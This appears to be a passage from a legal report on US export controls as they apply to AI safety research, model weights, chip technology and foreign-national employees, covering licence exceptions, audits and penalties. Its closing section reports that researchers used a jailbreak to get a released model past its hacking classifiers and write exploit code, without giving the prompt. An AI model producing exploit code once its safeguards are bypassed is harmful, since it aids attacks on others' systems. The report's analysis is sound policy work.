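### Where arms and nuclear rules take over

Some hazardous material falls outside the EAR because another agency has exclusive control over it. The State Department's ITAR cover unclassified technical data "directly related" to a military item. BIS warns that offensive military exploits may fall under the ITAR, which would then take precedence over the EAR99 treatment of ordinary exploits. A biological evaluation could also fall under the ITAR if it concerned an agent modified for use as a weapon. The State Department has a general policy of refusing ITAR licences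 for China.

The Department of Energy controls technology for producing special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain forms of uranium, under part 810 of its regulations. Those rules also treat a disclosure to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and China is among the countries for which they require specific authorisation. Information about nuclear weapon design is more restricted. The Atomic Energy Act can make it classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and never had access to government secrets. A team that tests a model's knowledge of these subjects needs to determine which agency has jurisdiction before it looks for an ECCN.

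### What model weights are in law

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the regulations that had created ECCN 4E091, and unreleased model weights have matched no entry on the list since. If an ordinary model's weights are subject to the EAR at all, they are therefore EAR99 and normally need no licence. Weights that the developer publishes leave the EAR under section 734.7, but the developer also loses control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

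How model weights should be classified under the export rules remains unsettled, which would matter if BIS created a new entry or issued another order. If weights were object code, the deemed-export rule would not stop a Chinese researcher from receiving a copy in San Francisco.

Most published legal opinion favours classifying model weights as technology. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology, but it cites Rozenshtein for the point, so the two are not independent. BIS took the same view in its January 2025 rule, which put weights in 4E091, where the letter E marks a technology entry. BIS later attacked the rule for stifling innovation, but that objection does not bear on whether weights are technology.

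Weights do not fit the definition of technology perfectly. The definition describes information that people need to make or use an item, such as a blueprint for a machine, and weights look more like the machine itself. However, someone who has only a model's architecture needs the weights to produce or operate a working copy, so the weights are arguably information necessary for production or operation in a fairly literal sense.

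The alternative is to treat weights as software, and Cremean (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, analyses AI as software. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people and useful mainly for running something. The Harvard essay calls object code "the inscrutable version actually executed by a computer", a phrase that fits weights fairly well, though the essay does not apply it to them. But the EAR describe object code as the result of converting source code into a form that equipment can execute. Training does not translate a human-written program, and the weights contain no instructions. A separate program reads them and does the arithmetic.

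Weights are a poor match for source code because a programmer can read source code but can understand almost nothing in a file of weights by looking at it. The one point in favour of calling them source code is that developers change a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, much as programmers edit source code.

A court might also decide that weights fit none of these categories because they are data that a program uses, not instructions or information for making an item. The EAR would then not cover them. BIS is unlikely to accept that argument because it once listed weights as technology, and a court would have to explain why a file that completes a working AI system is not an item of any kind. Weights seem most likely to count as technology, if only because the other categories fit worse.

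Even then, BIS would have to show that the researcher received the technology in a way the rule covers. Someone who opens a file of model weights sees billions of numbers and learns very little from them, so it is doubtful that inspection "reveals" anything. BIS could instead rely on the words "otherwise transferring", which fit the delivery of a usable copy. Its case would be strongest against an interpretability researcher, whose job is to learn from the weights how the model works.

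## The exclusions that remove most licence requirements for employees

A company needs a licence to send some technology on the Commerce Control List to Shanghai, but not to share it with a Chinese citizen in its San Francisco office. BIS exempts deemed exports from several of its rules on AI hardware, and licence exceptions let companies share most encryption and cyber technology with their own staff. A company still needs a licence to show a Chinese employee some of the safety research classified above, mainly expert protocols for listed pathogens.

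These exemptions, called "exclusions" in the EAR, remove the licence requirement for a release inside the United States. They are narrower than the exclusion for published work because the item stays on the list and sending it abroad still needs a licence.

### Advanced chips and their technology

"Regional stability" is one of the list's reasons for control. BIS uses it for the chips that companies buy to train large models, the fast memory used with them, some chipmaking machines, and related software and technology. The licence requirements for all of these items "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports", under paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. This is the rule as it stood in June 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online text.

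Suppose the company in the earlier example designs its own AI chip, powerful enough to fall under ECCN 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips. The chip's unpublished design files are then technology under ECCN 3E001. The company would need a licence to email them to Shanghai, but under this paragraph an engineer on an H-1B visa can read them at work without one. The exemption doesn't depend on employment, so it also covers visitors.

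The exemption depends on the reason for control. BIS's *Part 742* notes that many items are on the list for more than one reason, and paragraph (a)(6)(iv) removes only the regional-stability requirements in the three subparagraphs before it. If a piece of chip technology is also controlled for national security, and that control applies to China, the company still needs a licence. It therefore has to check every reason listed in the entry before relying on the exemption.

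### What changed in November 2026

BIS rewrote parts of section 742.6 in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). Its main measures concern where chips and computing power go:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them.
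- Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for buyers that have an American parent company.
- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip made for certain foreign designers falls outside the strictest controls.

None of these measures concerns what an employee reads in an American office. BIS announced no change to the deemed-export exemption in its summary of the rule. The summary places the new requirement for the five countries in paragraph (a)(6)(iii), directly before the exemption, so the exemption most likely still stands at (a)(6)(iv). A company should confirm this in the amended Code before relying on it, because BIS also removed a worldwide licence requirement from the same paragraph.

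BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley Rein adds that, in BIS's view, a company exports nothing when foreign users run software on its American server, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The new rule narrows this position on remote access for large amounts of computing power but does not, on its face, overturn it. This gives some reassurance to a company that lets a Chinese visitor try an unreleased model in a chat window, though the model's answers can still contain controlled technology.

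### The short life of ECCN 4E091

The November rule also removed ECCN 4E091, the only entry that BIS had ever written for AI models. BIS introduced the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, along with a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips.

The entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need almost four months to do that much work. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the entry left out open models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open ones. A closed model would therefore drop out of the entry once someone published a stronger open model.

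Paragraph (a)(13) of section 742.6 required a licence to export these weights to any country. Without an exemption, an American company would have needed a licence before a British or Canadian researcher on a work visa could handle the weights of its best model. BIS therefore exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in a listed country, or with a parent company there. Deemed exports happen inside the United States, so the exemption would have made little sense if the list had left out the United States.

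The exemption depended on the employer's home country and the recipient's job, not on the recipient's nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff could have worked directly with the weights in San Francisco. Copying the weights to a server in Beijing would still have required a licence.

The exclusions did not cover visitors. A company would have needed a licence before giving a copy of the weights to a professor from Beijing who was spending a month with its interpretability team. The same was probably true of a summer intern, since section 734.20 defines a permanent and regular employee as someone employed for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time for the company under its direction. New hires were a harder case, because in section 742.6 BIS gives "newly hired" staff as an example of people who may not be permanent and regular employees. On that reading,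 the company might have needed a licence in April for a researcher who had joined in March.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

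The formal rescission took another 18 months. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026. Throughout this period, a company formally needed a licence to give a Chinese visitor a copy of its best model's weights, although BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. It also reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release announcing the rescission was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress.

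The rule that took effect in November 2026 removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. No entry now covers weights, so neither employees nor visitors need an exemption to receive them. If BIS restores the control, the staff exemption in (a)(13) would be an obvious starting point, but BIS would not have to exempt staff. Its June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including permanent staff.

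### Chip technology that stays restricted for Chinese nationals

BIS adopted narrower exclusions in September 2024, when it added worldwide licence requirements for quantum computers, certain chipmaking equipment and a new type of transistor. These requirements are in paragraph (a)(10) of section 742.6. A company can release most of the technology and software involved to a foreign person in the United States without a licence, unless that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 or D:5, both of which include China. Technology for certain plasma-etching machines is exempt for everyone.

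A grandfather clause lets some employees and contractors keep receiving the technology, including later versions of it, whatever their nationality. It covers those who already worked for a company subject to the control on 6 September 2024, unless they are on a government list of restricted parties. They don't have to be permanent and regular employees, so the clause covers someone who had started work only the week before. The wording leaves it unclear whether a person who has since moved to another company is still covered, and a cautious employer would assume that they are not.

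The clause's one gap for Chinese nationals is access to technology in ECCN 3E905 for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs). In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side. This reduces leakage in very small transistors, and chipmakers use the design in their most advanced processes.

BIS issued a general licence that lets companies share GAAFET technology with existing staff without applying for individual licences. A company that hired a Chinese engineer in 2025 would have to apply for an individual licence before sharing the technology with that engineer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* says that the general licence requires annual reports, and that BIS wrote the deemed-export exclusions to avoid disrupting research already under way.

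Companies such as Google, which designs its own AI chips, have to take these rules seriously because their engineers may work with a chip factory on the details of its newest process, and some of those details could fall under 3E905. A Chinese engineer who joined in 2025 might be free to read the overall design of an export-controlled AI chip under (a)(6)(iv), but still need a licence to learn how the factory makes its transistors.

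Safety researchers rarely need to know how transistors are made. An interpretability researcher, for example, studies the numbers inside a model, which don't depend on the chip's transistors. The most likely exception is a safety project on hardware, such as one that designs a tamper-resistant circuit to record how a chip is used. Even then, paragraph (a)(10) would matter only if the project used controlled details of the manufacturing process.

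### Encryption and cyber technology

The unpublished attack on an encryption scheme and the explanations in the cyber evaluation are on the control list, so the company has to look for a licence exception.

Licence exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the EAR, covers encryption items, including the cryptanalytic technology in ECCN 5E002. Paragraph (a)(2) lets a US company release these items to foreign nationals who are its employees, individual contractors or interns, provided the items are for internal company use, which includes developing new products. The paragraph does not exclude Chinese citizens, so the H-1B researcher can read an explanation of the attack while working on it for the company.

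ENC is broader than the old exemption for model weights because it explicitly covers interns and individual contractors. A Chinese doctoral student working as the company's own summer intern can see the attack, but a visiting professor who gives a seminar and stays for the afternoon cannot, unless the company has a licence or another exception applies. Calling the professor an "intern" for the day would be risky, particularly if a Chinese university were still paying the professor's salary.

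The internal-use condition also limits what the company can do with the material. If the H-1B researcher works on a joint project with an outside laboratory, the company would have to consider whether it is releasing the technology for its own use or the laboratory's.

Licence exception ACE, in section 740.22, covers cybersecurity items, including technology for developing intrusion software. It generally does not allow exports to private users located in China, but that restriction does not apply to deemed exports. An AI company can therefore usually show the explanations in a cyber evaluation to an employee or visitor in the United States who is a Chinese citizen. The exception is mostly unavailable if the recipient is acting for a Chinese government body. It is also unavailable if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the technology to interfere with computer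 systems without permission.

In the example at the start of this report, the explanations of how the model broke into the test network may well be on the control list, but the company can most likely show them to its new Chinese researcher under ACE. It would rely on ENC instead for any part that explains how to defeat encryption. The company still has to confirm that the conditions of both exceptions are met, and should keep a record of its reasoning.

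No comparable exemption covers the biological protocols. Section 742.2, which sets the licence requirements for listed pathogens and the technology to produce them, has no exclusion for deemed exports, so a Chinese employee needs a licence for that technology just as a visitor does.

### When EAR99 material needs a licence

Most safety research is EAR99, so the company needs no exemption to share it. The company may still need a licence under part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular uses and users and can apply to anything subject to the EAR, even if it is not on the control list.

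The restrictions on use cover nuclear activities, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, among other things, and generally depend on what the exporter knows. Suppose a researcher asks a colleague for the company's unpublished training method and mentions that a friend in China wants it for a missile-guidance project. Although the method is EAR99, the company would need a licence to share it, because the colleague now has reason to think it will help a missile programme. If the researcher had asked for the method to do their own job, their Chinese citizenship alone would not give the company that knowledge.

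The restrictions on users matter more often, especially for visitors such as scholars on leave from a Chinese university on the Entity List. For many listed organisations, BIS requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, so even EAR99 interpretability notes could need one.

A full-time researcher in San Francisco who has kept a part-time post at a listed university could raise the same problem, so a company has reason to ask all its staff about outside appointments.

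It can be hard to tell whether a visitor's employer is restricted, because an unlisted employer may belong to a listed company. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's licence requirements to any organisation at least 50% owned by listed ones (International Trade Insights, 2025). Six weeks later, after a trade deal with China, BIS (2025) suspended this ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and the suspension may be extended. A company that hosts someone from a listed firm's subsidiary should therefore check whether the rule is in force on the day of the visit.

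Showing advanced chip technology to visitors from Chinese companies, even unlisted ones, may also require a licence. BIS requires a licence to send advanced computing items to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company's office is. This requirement dates from 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it had survived the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement is in part 744, so the deemed-export exemption in section 742.6 does not remove it. If BIS treated the visitor as a stand-in for the employer, as it does with the Entity List, an American AI company could need a licence to show its chip design to an engineer from a Chinese technology firm, although it would not need one to show the same files to a Chinese engineer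 on its own staff.

Part 744 also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly. BIS based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on section 744.22, which covers military-intelligence users.

### Results for the six kinds of material

The table shows how these rules apply to the six kinds of unpublished material classified earlier when the company has decided to keep the material private and shares it inside the United States. Both recipients are Chinese citizens without a green card, protected status, or more recent citizenship or residency elsewhere. Neither has ties to a restricted organisation, and no special order applies.

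| Material | Likely classification | Chinese-citizen employee | Chinese-citizen visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability method | EAR99 | No licence | No licence |
| Alignment training recipe | EAR99 | No licence | No licence |
| Cyber evaluation: scores and finished exploits | EAR99 | No licence | No licence |
| Cyber evaluation: explanations of how to build an exploit | 4E001.c | Usually no licence, under ACE | Usually no licence, under ACE, unless acting for a government body |
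| Biological evaluation: unpublished steps specific to producing a listed pathogen | 1E001 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Explanation of a working attack on an encryption scheme | 5E002 | No licence, under ENC, for internal company use | Licence needed |
| Weights of an unreleased model | EAR99, if subject to the EAR at all | No licence | No licence |

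## How a licence works, how often one is needed, and what enforcement has found

The unpublished steps for producing a listed pathogen are the only material in the table above that needs a licence before the company can show it to a Chinese employee. If the new researcher's job is to grade a model's answers against those steps, the company files its first export paperwork with the immigration authorities, before the researcher starts work.

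### One application from start to finish

To employ a foreign worker on most work visas, a company files Form I-129 with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The form includes an export certification for workers on an H-1B, an L-1 (for staff transferring from a foreign office) or an O-1A (for people of extraordinary ability in fields such as science). Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that the employer must attest either that it needs no licence to release technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will obtain it before giving the worker access.

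The company in the example would answer that a licence is required, but for a colleague who will work only on interpretability, it would answer that none is. The certification records what the employer expected when it filed, so if the interpretability researcher joins the biology team a year later, the company has to get a licence first, even if it has no other form to file. Some people the rule covers never appear on the form, such as a Chinese graduate working on a student visa.

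The company next decides exactly which technology the researcher needs to see. It can leave out anything that needs no licence, and classify the rest under ECCN 1E001. It could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification, but in fiscal year 2023 BIS took an average of 201 days to answer such requests and 38 days to process a licence application, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A company that is fairly sure of the ECCN would do better to apply for the licence straight away.

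GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), an audit of the deemed-export system, describes what a company must submit to apply for a licence. Every application lists the technology, its ECCN, the intended use, the recipient and the destination, which here is China. For a deemed export, the employer adds the person's résumé, visa type and list of publications. One application can cover several people, and a company can apply for more than one licence for the same person if the technologies differ.

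Other departments then advise BIS on the application. The State Department considers whether the release could contribute to weapons proliferation. The Defense Department reviews technical, policy and intelligence concerns, and can ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about people from certain countries. The Department of Energy handles nuclear matters and some other technologies, and the FBI checks its records if BIS asks. When the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a committee of assistant secretaries. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2023, and 45 went to the higher committee.

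BIS can approve the application, deny it or return it without a decision. Approval almost always comes with security conditions, and GAO reported that Defense officials considered these conditions critical to their willingness to recommend many of the licences. Typical conditions bar the employee from using high-performance computers unmonitored, helping to design computers above a set performance limit, or seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. For the biology researcher, a comparable condition might limit access to protocols for named organisms.

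Many licences also require the company to write procedures for meeting the conditions and send BIS a copy. Companies usually put these in a technology control plan, which sets out how they will keep controlled technology from unauthorised people. Under its plan, the company in this case might keep the protocols in a folder that only four named people can open, specify where those people may discuss the protocols, and make someone responsible for ending the researcher's access when the project finishes.

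The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, against a statutory benchmark of 90, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. An application for a Chinese national may take longer. The head of BIS testified that applications involving China averaged about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with 40 for all applications, according to JW Insights, a Chinese technology news service. If China cases still take nearly twice as long as the average, a licence for a Chinese researcher could take about four months. This estimate is rough because both averages include shipments of goods.

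While the application is pending, the researcher can start any work that needs no licence or that an exception covers, such as reading the evaluation's scores and testing the model on unlisted organisms. They cannot see the controlled protocols until the licence is granted. A manager who forwards even one page of them early, because approval seems certain, has made an unlicensed export.

From April to December 2025, BIS granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in a sanctioned country. An AI company that needs a licence to show EAR99 notes to a scholar on leave from a Chinese university on the list will probably not get one.

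### How often companies apply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, down from 37,943 in fiscal 2023. Of the fiscal 2023 applications, it approved 85%, returned 13% and denied 2%. Its annual reports for those two years don't give separate licensing figures for deemed exports. BIS has published those in a separate series, and the latest edition on its list of licensing analyses covers 2018 to 2022.

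BIS processed 942 deemed-export applications in 2021. It processed 41,446 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, so deemed exports made up about 2% of the total. The share is approximate because the fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year. Companies and universities made 825 deemed-export applications in 2001, so the number had changed little in two decades.

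The Commerce Department approved 822 of those 825. Recent figures for China look much less favourable, but they combine deemed exports with other exports. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023) quotes a BIS official's testimony that the government denied or returned about 26% of that year's China applications. Many of these applications would have been for shipments to Chinese companies rather than for showing a document to an employee in California.

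Approval rates are also a poor guide to how strict BIS is. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that companies rarely apply when they expect a denial. An employer that expects to be denied a licence for a Chinese researcher can give the work to someone else, and that decision never appears in the statistics.

Chinese nationals have long been the largest group covered by these licences. In 2002 they accounted for more than 70% of the people covered, according to the news service USINFO (2002). GAO found that one country accounted for 55% of the people licensed in fiscal years 2004 to 2009. The public version of the audit omits the country's name, but it was almost certainly China. By contrast, China was the destination in only 13% of all licence applications in fiscal 2018 to 2022 (24,048 of 189,814), according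 to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). The periods differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that China accounts for a much larger share of deemed-export licensing than of export licensing in general.

GAO also broke the 2004–2009 licences down by technology:

| Technology | Share of deemed-export licences |
|---|---|
| Computers | 32% |
| Telecommunications and information security | 26% |
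| Electronics | 25% |
| Materials processing | 6% |
| Materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins | 5% |
| Propulsion systems and space vehicles | 4% |
| Navigation and avionics | 3% |
| Lasers and sensors | 1% |

The biology researcher's licence would fall in a category that accounted for only a twentieth of the total. Little can be inferred about AI models from the large share for computers, because the control list had no entry for such models at the time. The shares may have changed since then, although the chip controls of October 2022 should have added few applications, because BIS exempted deemed exports from them.

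There appears to be no public count of deemed-export applications from AI companies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) lists the usual applicants as universities, research institutions, biochemical firms, and the medical and computer sectors, but gives no numbers.

### Licences compared with work visas

One way to look for missing applications is to compare the number of people licensed with the number of foreigners in technical jobs. For 13 "countries of concern" over fiscal years 2004 to 2009, GAO compared the number of people covered by deemed-export licences with the number approved for H-1B visas in engineering, computing, the physical sciences and the life sciences. The country names below are inferences, based on the fact that Indians have long received most H-1B visas and Chinese nationals most deemed-export licences.

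| Country | H-1B approvals | People licensed | Licensed people per 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably India | 818,000 | 444 | 0.5 |
| Probably China | 149,000 | 2,184 | 15 |
| The other 11 countries | about 82,000 | 550 | 7 |
| All 13 countries | about 1,049,000 | 3,178 | 3 |

For China, the ratio is 2,184 to 149,000, or about 1.5%. A more recent ratio would require the number of Chinese nationals licensed and the number approved for H-1B visas in the same year, and the BIS annual reports include neither.

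Most people with technical visas never need controlled technology, so the 1.5% figure doesn't by itself show that employers were ignoring the rule. A programmer who maintains a shopping website, for example, needs no licence, whatever their nationality. The two counts also aren't directly comparable, because licences cover people on other visas too, and if the visa figures include renewals, they count some workers twice.

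The Commerce Department told GAO that the overall ratio was about right, because companies also needed licences for about 0.3% of ordinary exports. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two percentages should be similar. GAO's argument was stronger, because we can't infer how many engineers need a licence from the share of machine parts that need one.

Commerce also offered more plausible explanations, including a licence exception for technology that covered nationals of three of the countries and the movement of advanced research to other parts of the world. Its officials also said that employers have a commercial reason to guard their secrets anyway. But the department's own enforcement staff told GAO that many small and medium-sized employers had no means of protecting sensitive technology.

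The difference between China and India is more informative than the overall ratio. Relative to visa approvals, Chinese nationals were about 27 times as likely as Indian nationals to have a licence. If employers had been unaware of the rule, they would not have applied for either group. Differences in the jobs people did may explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that at least some employers were checking nationality against the control list. We can't infer from it how many others should have applied and didn't.

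To measure compliance, someone would have to sample visa holders and check what each one's job involved. GAO recommended this in 2011, and Commerce agreed. Without such a study, a low count could reflect either good or poor compliance.

This is especially true of AI companies, because they can share most of their unpublished research without a licence. A company with 200 Chinese researchers and no licences might be following the rules, or it might never have checked what was in its biology evaluations. An outsider could not tell which without seeing how the company had classified its files.

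### What the auditors found

In 2002, Congress asked GAO to assess whether the Commerce Department made sure that companies applied for licences when they needed them and kept to the licence conditions. GAO found weaknesses in both areas. It recommended that Commerce use all available immigration data to find people who might need a licence, and set up a programme to monitor licence holders. Commerce replied that its monitoring was already effective, but said it would explore whether the recommendations were practical.

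Commerce screened visa applications made abroad, but not applications to change status made by people already in the United States. It would therefore have missed a Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and moved straight to an H-1B job, as many AI researchers do. About 361,000 people applied from inside the country to change to H-1B status in fiscal years 2004 to 2009.

When GAO reviewed the subject again in 2011, Commerce had cut back even its overseas screening. It had checked about 54,000 visa applications in fiscal 2001 and referred about 160 for follow-up. In fiscal 2009 it checked 150 and referred one. Officials said that working from leads and intelligence instead produced better investigations, but they gave GAO no documents supporting this. They had a point about efficiency, since the old system referred only about one application in 340.

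The certification on Form I-129 came out of these audits. Officials hoped that it would make employers think about the rule, and that a false answer could support a prosecution when they could not prove a wilful violation. But USCIS told GAO that it could not track the answers electronically, which made them less useful for finding companies that should have applied for a licence.

Progress on monitoring was no better. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2004) examined compliance by companies, universities and federal laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general took part in that year's review. GAO later reported that the Commerce inspectors had found that BIS made no on-site checks of licence holders. As a result, the same companies kept receiving licences whether or not they had met the conditions of earlier ones. BIS started a monitoring programme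 in fiscal 2006 and dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and competing priorities. It still stated in many licences that it would monitor compliance.

For its 2011 audit, GAO also met representatives of 33 companies, universities and other organisations in Boston, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington. Most said that many smaller companies did not know about the rule, particularly in fast-growing fields such as biotechnology. GAO did not choose them at random, so their views can't be generalised to all employers. But their account is consistent with the government's own record, which shows that Commerce reached only about 11% of the roughly 300 companies and universities it had planned to brief on deemed exports. An AI start-up today is in much the same position as those biotechnology firms, with a young workforce from many countries and perhaps no export lawyer.

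Even a large federal agency could get the rule wrong. In 2004 the inspector general asked BIS to clarify what counts as technology for the "use" of a controlled item. In 2006 BIS confirmed its narrow reading, under which technology counts only if it covers all six listed activities. Two years later it told the National Institutes of Health, which employed foreign scientists in secure laboratories, to apply for licences. The institutes filed 37 applications over 17 months. BIS approved 28 and returned nine, then told the institutes orally that they had not needed to apply, though the definition had not changed in the meantime.

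The auditors treated missed applications as the main danger. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, which reported in 2007, gave more weight to the costs of the rule. It accepted that the rule could keep advanced civilian technology from foreign militaries, but noted that American companies and universities bore expenses under it that their overseas competitors did not. It also reported that 65% of American manufacturers were short of qualified staff, and that foreign workers on H-1B visas could fill many of the jobs.

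The same disagreement arose again in 2023, over the exemption that lets Chinese employees see advanced chip technology without a licence. The inspector general issued an alert warning that the exemption could allow the technology to reach China's military. BIS and the other departments had concluded that requiring licences could damage American companies' innovation and technological lead. BIS told the inspectors it relied partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign employees see, but the inspectors found that it did not test whether those systems worked. They suggested that BIS draw up a plan to reduce the risk. They cited no case of an employee using the exemption to pass technology to China, so the alert is better evidence of a gap in oversight than of leaks.

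A senior BIS official told the same inspectors that the agency had carried out GAO's 2002 recommendations. The inspectors did not verify this, and the statement did not cover the 2011 recommendations.

In 2024 the inspector general gave a more favourable assessment of how BIS handles the applications it receives. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* reports that inspectors examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none of those 76 approvals broke the rules. The audit could not detect companies that should have applied but never did.

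### Penalties

Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine at a little over $374,000 for each violation. BIS may instead charge twice the value of the transaction, which can raise the limit. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could harm an AI company with customers and offices abroad more than a fine would.

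The penalties companies have paid for deemed exports are much smaller. In fiscal years 2004 to 2009, the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, an average of roughly $164,000 per company. The largest fine was $560,000, for releasing technical data to one foreign national. Nationals of a single country, which GAO did not name, were involved in nine of the 16 cases that led to penalties and in all three criminal cases.

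One settlement from that period is known to involve a Chinese employee. New Focus, a company in San Jose, paid $200,000 in 2004, according to FindLaw's *Bureau of Information and Security Announces Final Penalty Guidance Rule*. After customs officers detained its shipments of amplifiers to three countries, the company investigated and discovered that it had also let two Iranian employees and one Chinese employee see controlled manufacturing technology without licences. The settlement covered the amplifiers as well, so it is unknown how much of the penalty was for the Chinese employee's access.

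The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) announced that Intevac, a manufacturer in Santa Clara, would pay $115,000 over five violations. Intevac had given a Russian engineer at its headquarters access to drawings, blueprints and identification numbers for parts. It discovered the mistake, reported it voluntarily and applied for a licence, but failed to stop further releases while BIS considered the application. BIS charged it with making those later releases knowingly, and treated this as an aggravating factor.

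One of the five charges in the Intevac case concerned similar drawings that the company had sent to its subsidiary in Shenzhen, China. The drawings were for a product used in making hard disk drives. In its order, the Bureau of Industry and Security classified them under ECCN 3E001 and said they needed a licence for national-security reasons.

Export Law Blog made a fair criticism of how BIS had defined the release to the engineer. Intevac had given him a password to a server that held the drawings, and the blog argued that handing over a password was neither "visual inspection" nor an "oral exchange", the terms in the regulation at the time. On the same facts today, BIS would have a clearer legal basis in the separate rule on passwords, but it would need to show what the company knew.

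The largest recent penalties under the EAR involve sales to restricted organisations. BIS closed 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025 and imposed about $108 million in civil penalties. Cadence Design Systems accounted for $95 million of that because it supplied chip-design tools and technology to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. BIS does not describe any of the 53 cases as a deemed export. Most of them concern guns and ammunition, Russian airlines, or shipments to sanctioned countries and listed companies.

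Disclosures to foreign persons have contributed to a much larger penalty under the arms rules (ITAR). Upadhyay cites Boeing's $51 million settlement of charges that included unauthorised transfers of defence technical data to foreign persons. The settlement also covered other violations, and the ITAR control far more of what a defence contractor's engineers handle than the EAR control of an AI company's research.

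None of the deemed-export penalties described here involved AI software or models, and neither did any of the administrative cases BIS listed for fiscal 2025. Prosecutors have charged people with stealing AI secrets, but that crime does not depend on the export rules. An AI company therefore has to judge its risk from cases about blueprints and amplifiers. Both New Focus and Intevac reported their own violations, which suggests that BIS may never learn of a mistake unless the company looks for it.

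## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models and its foreign employees

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Before the order, Anthropic could let its Chinese, Canadian and British employees use both models without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing any control-list entry that covered them. The government withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

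### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

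Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon took the finding to Anthropic first, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the issue with US officials on 12 June. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed.

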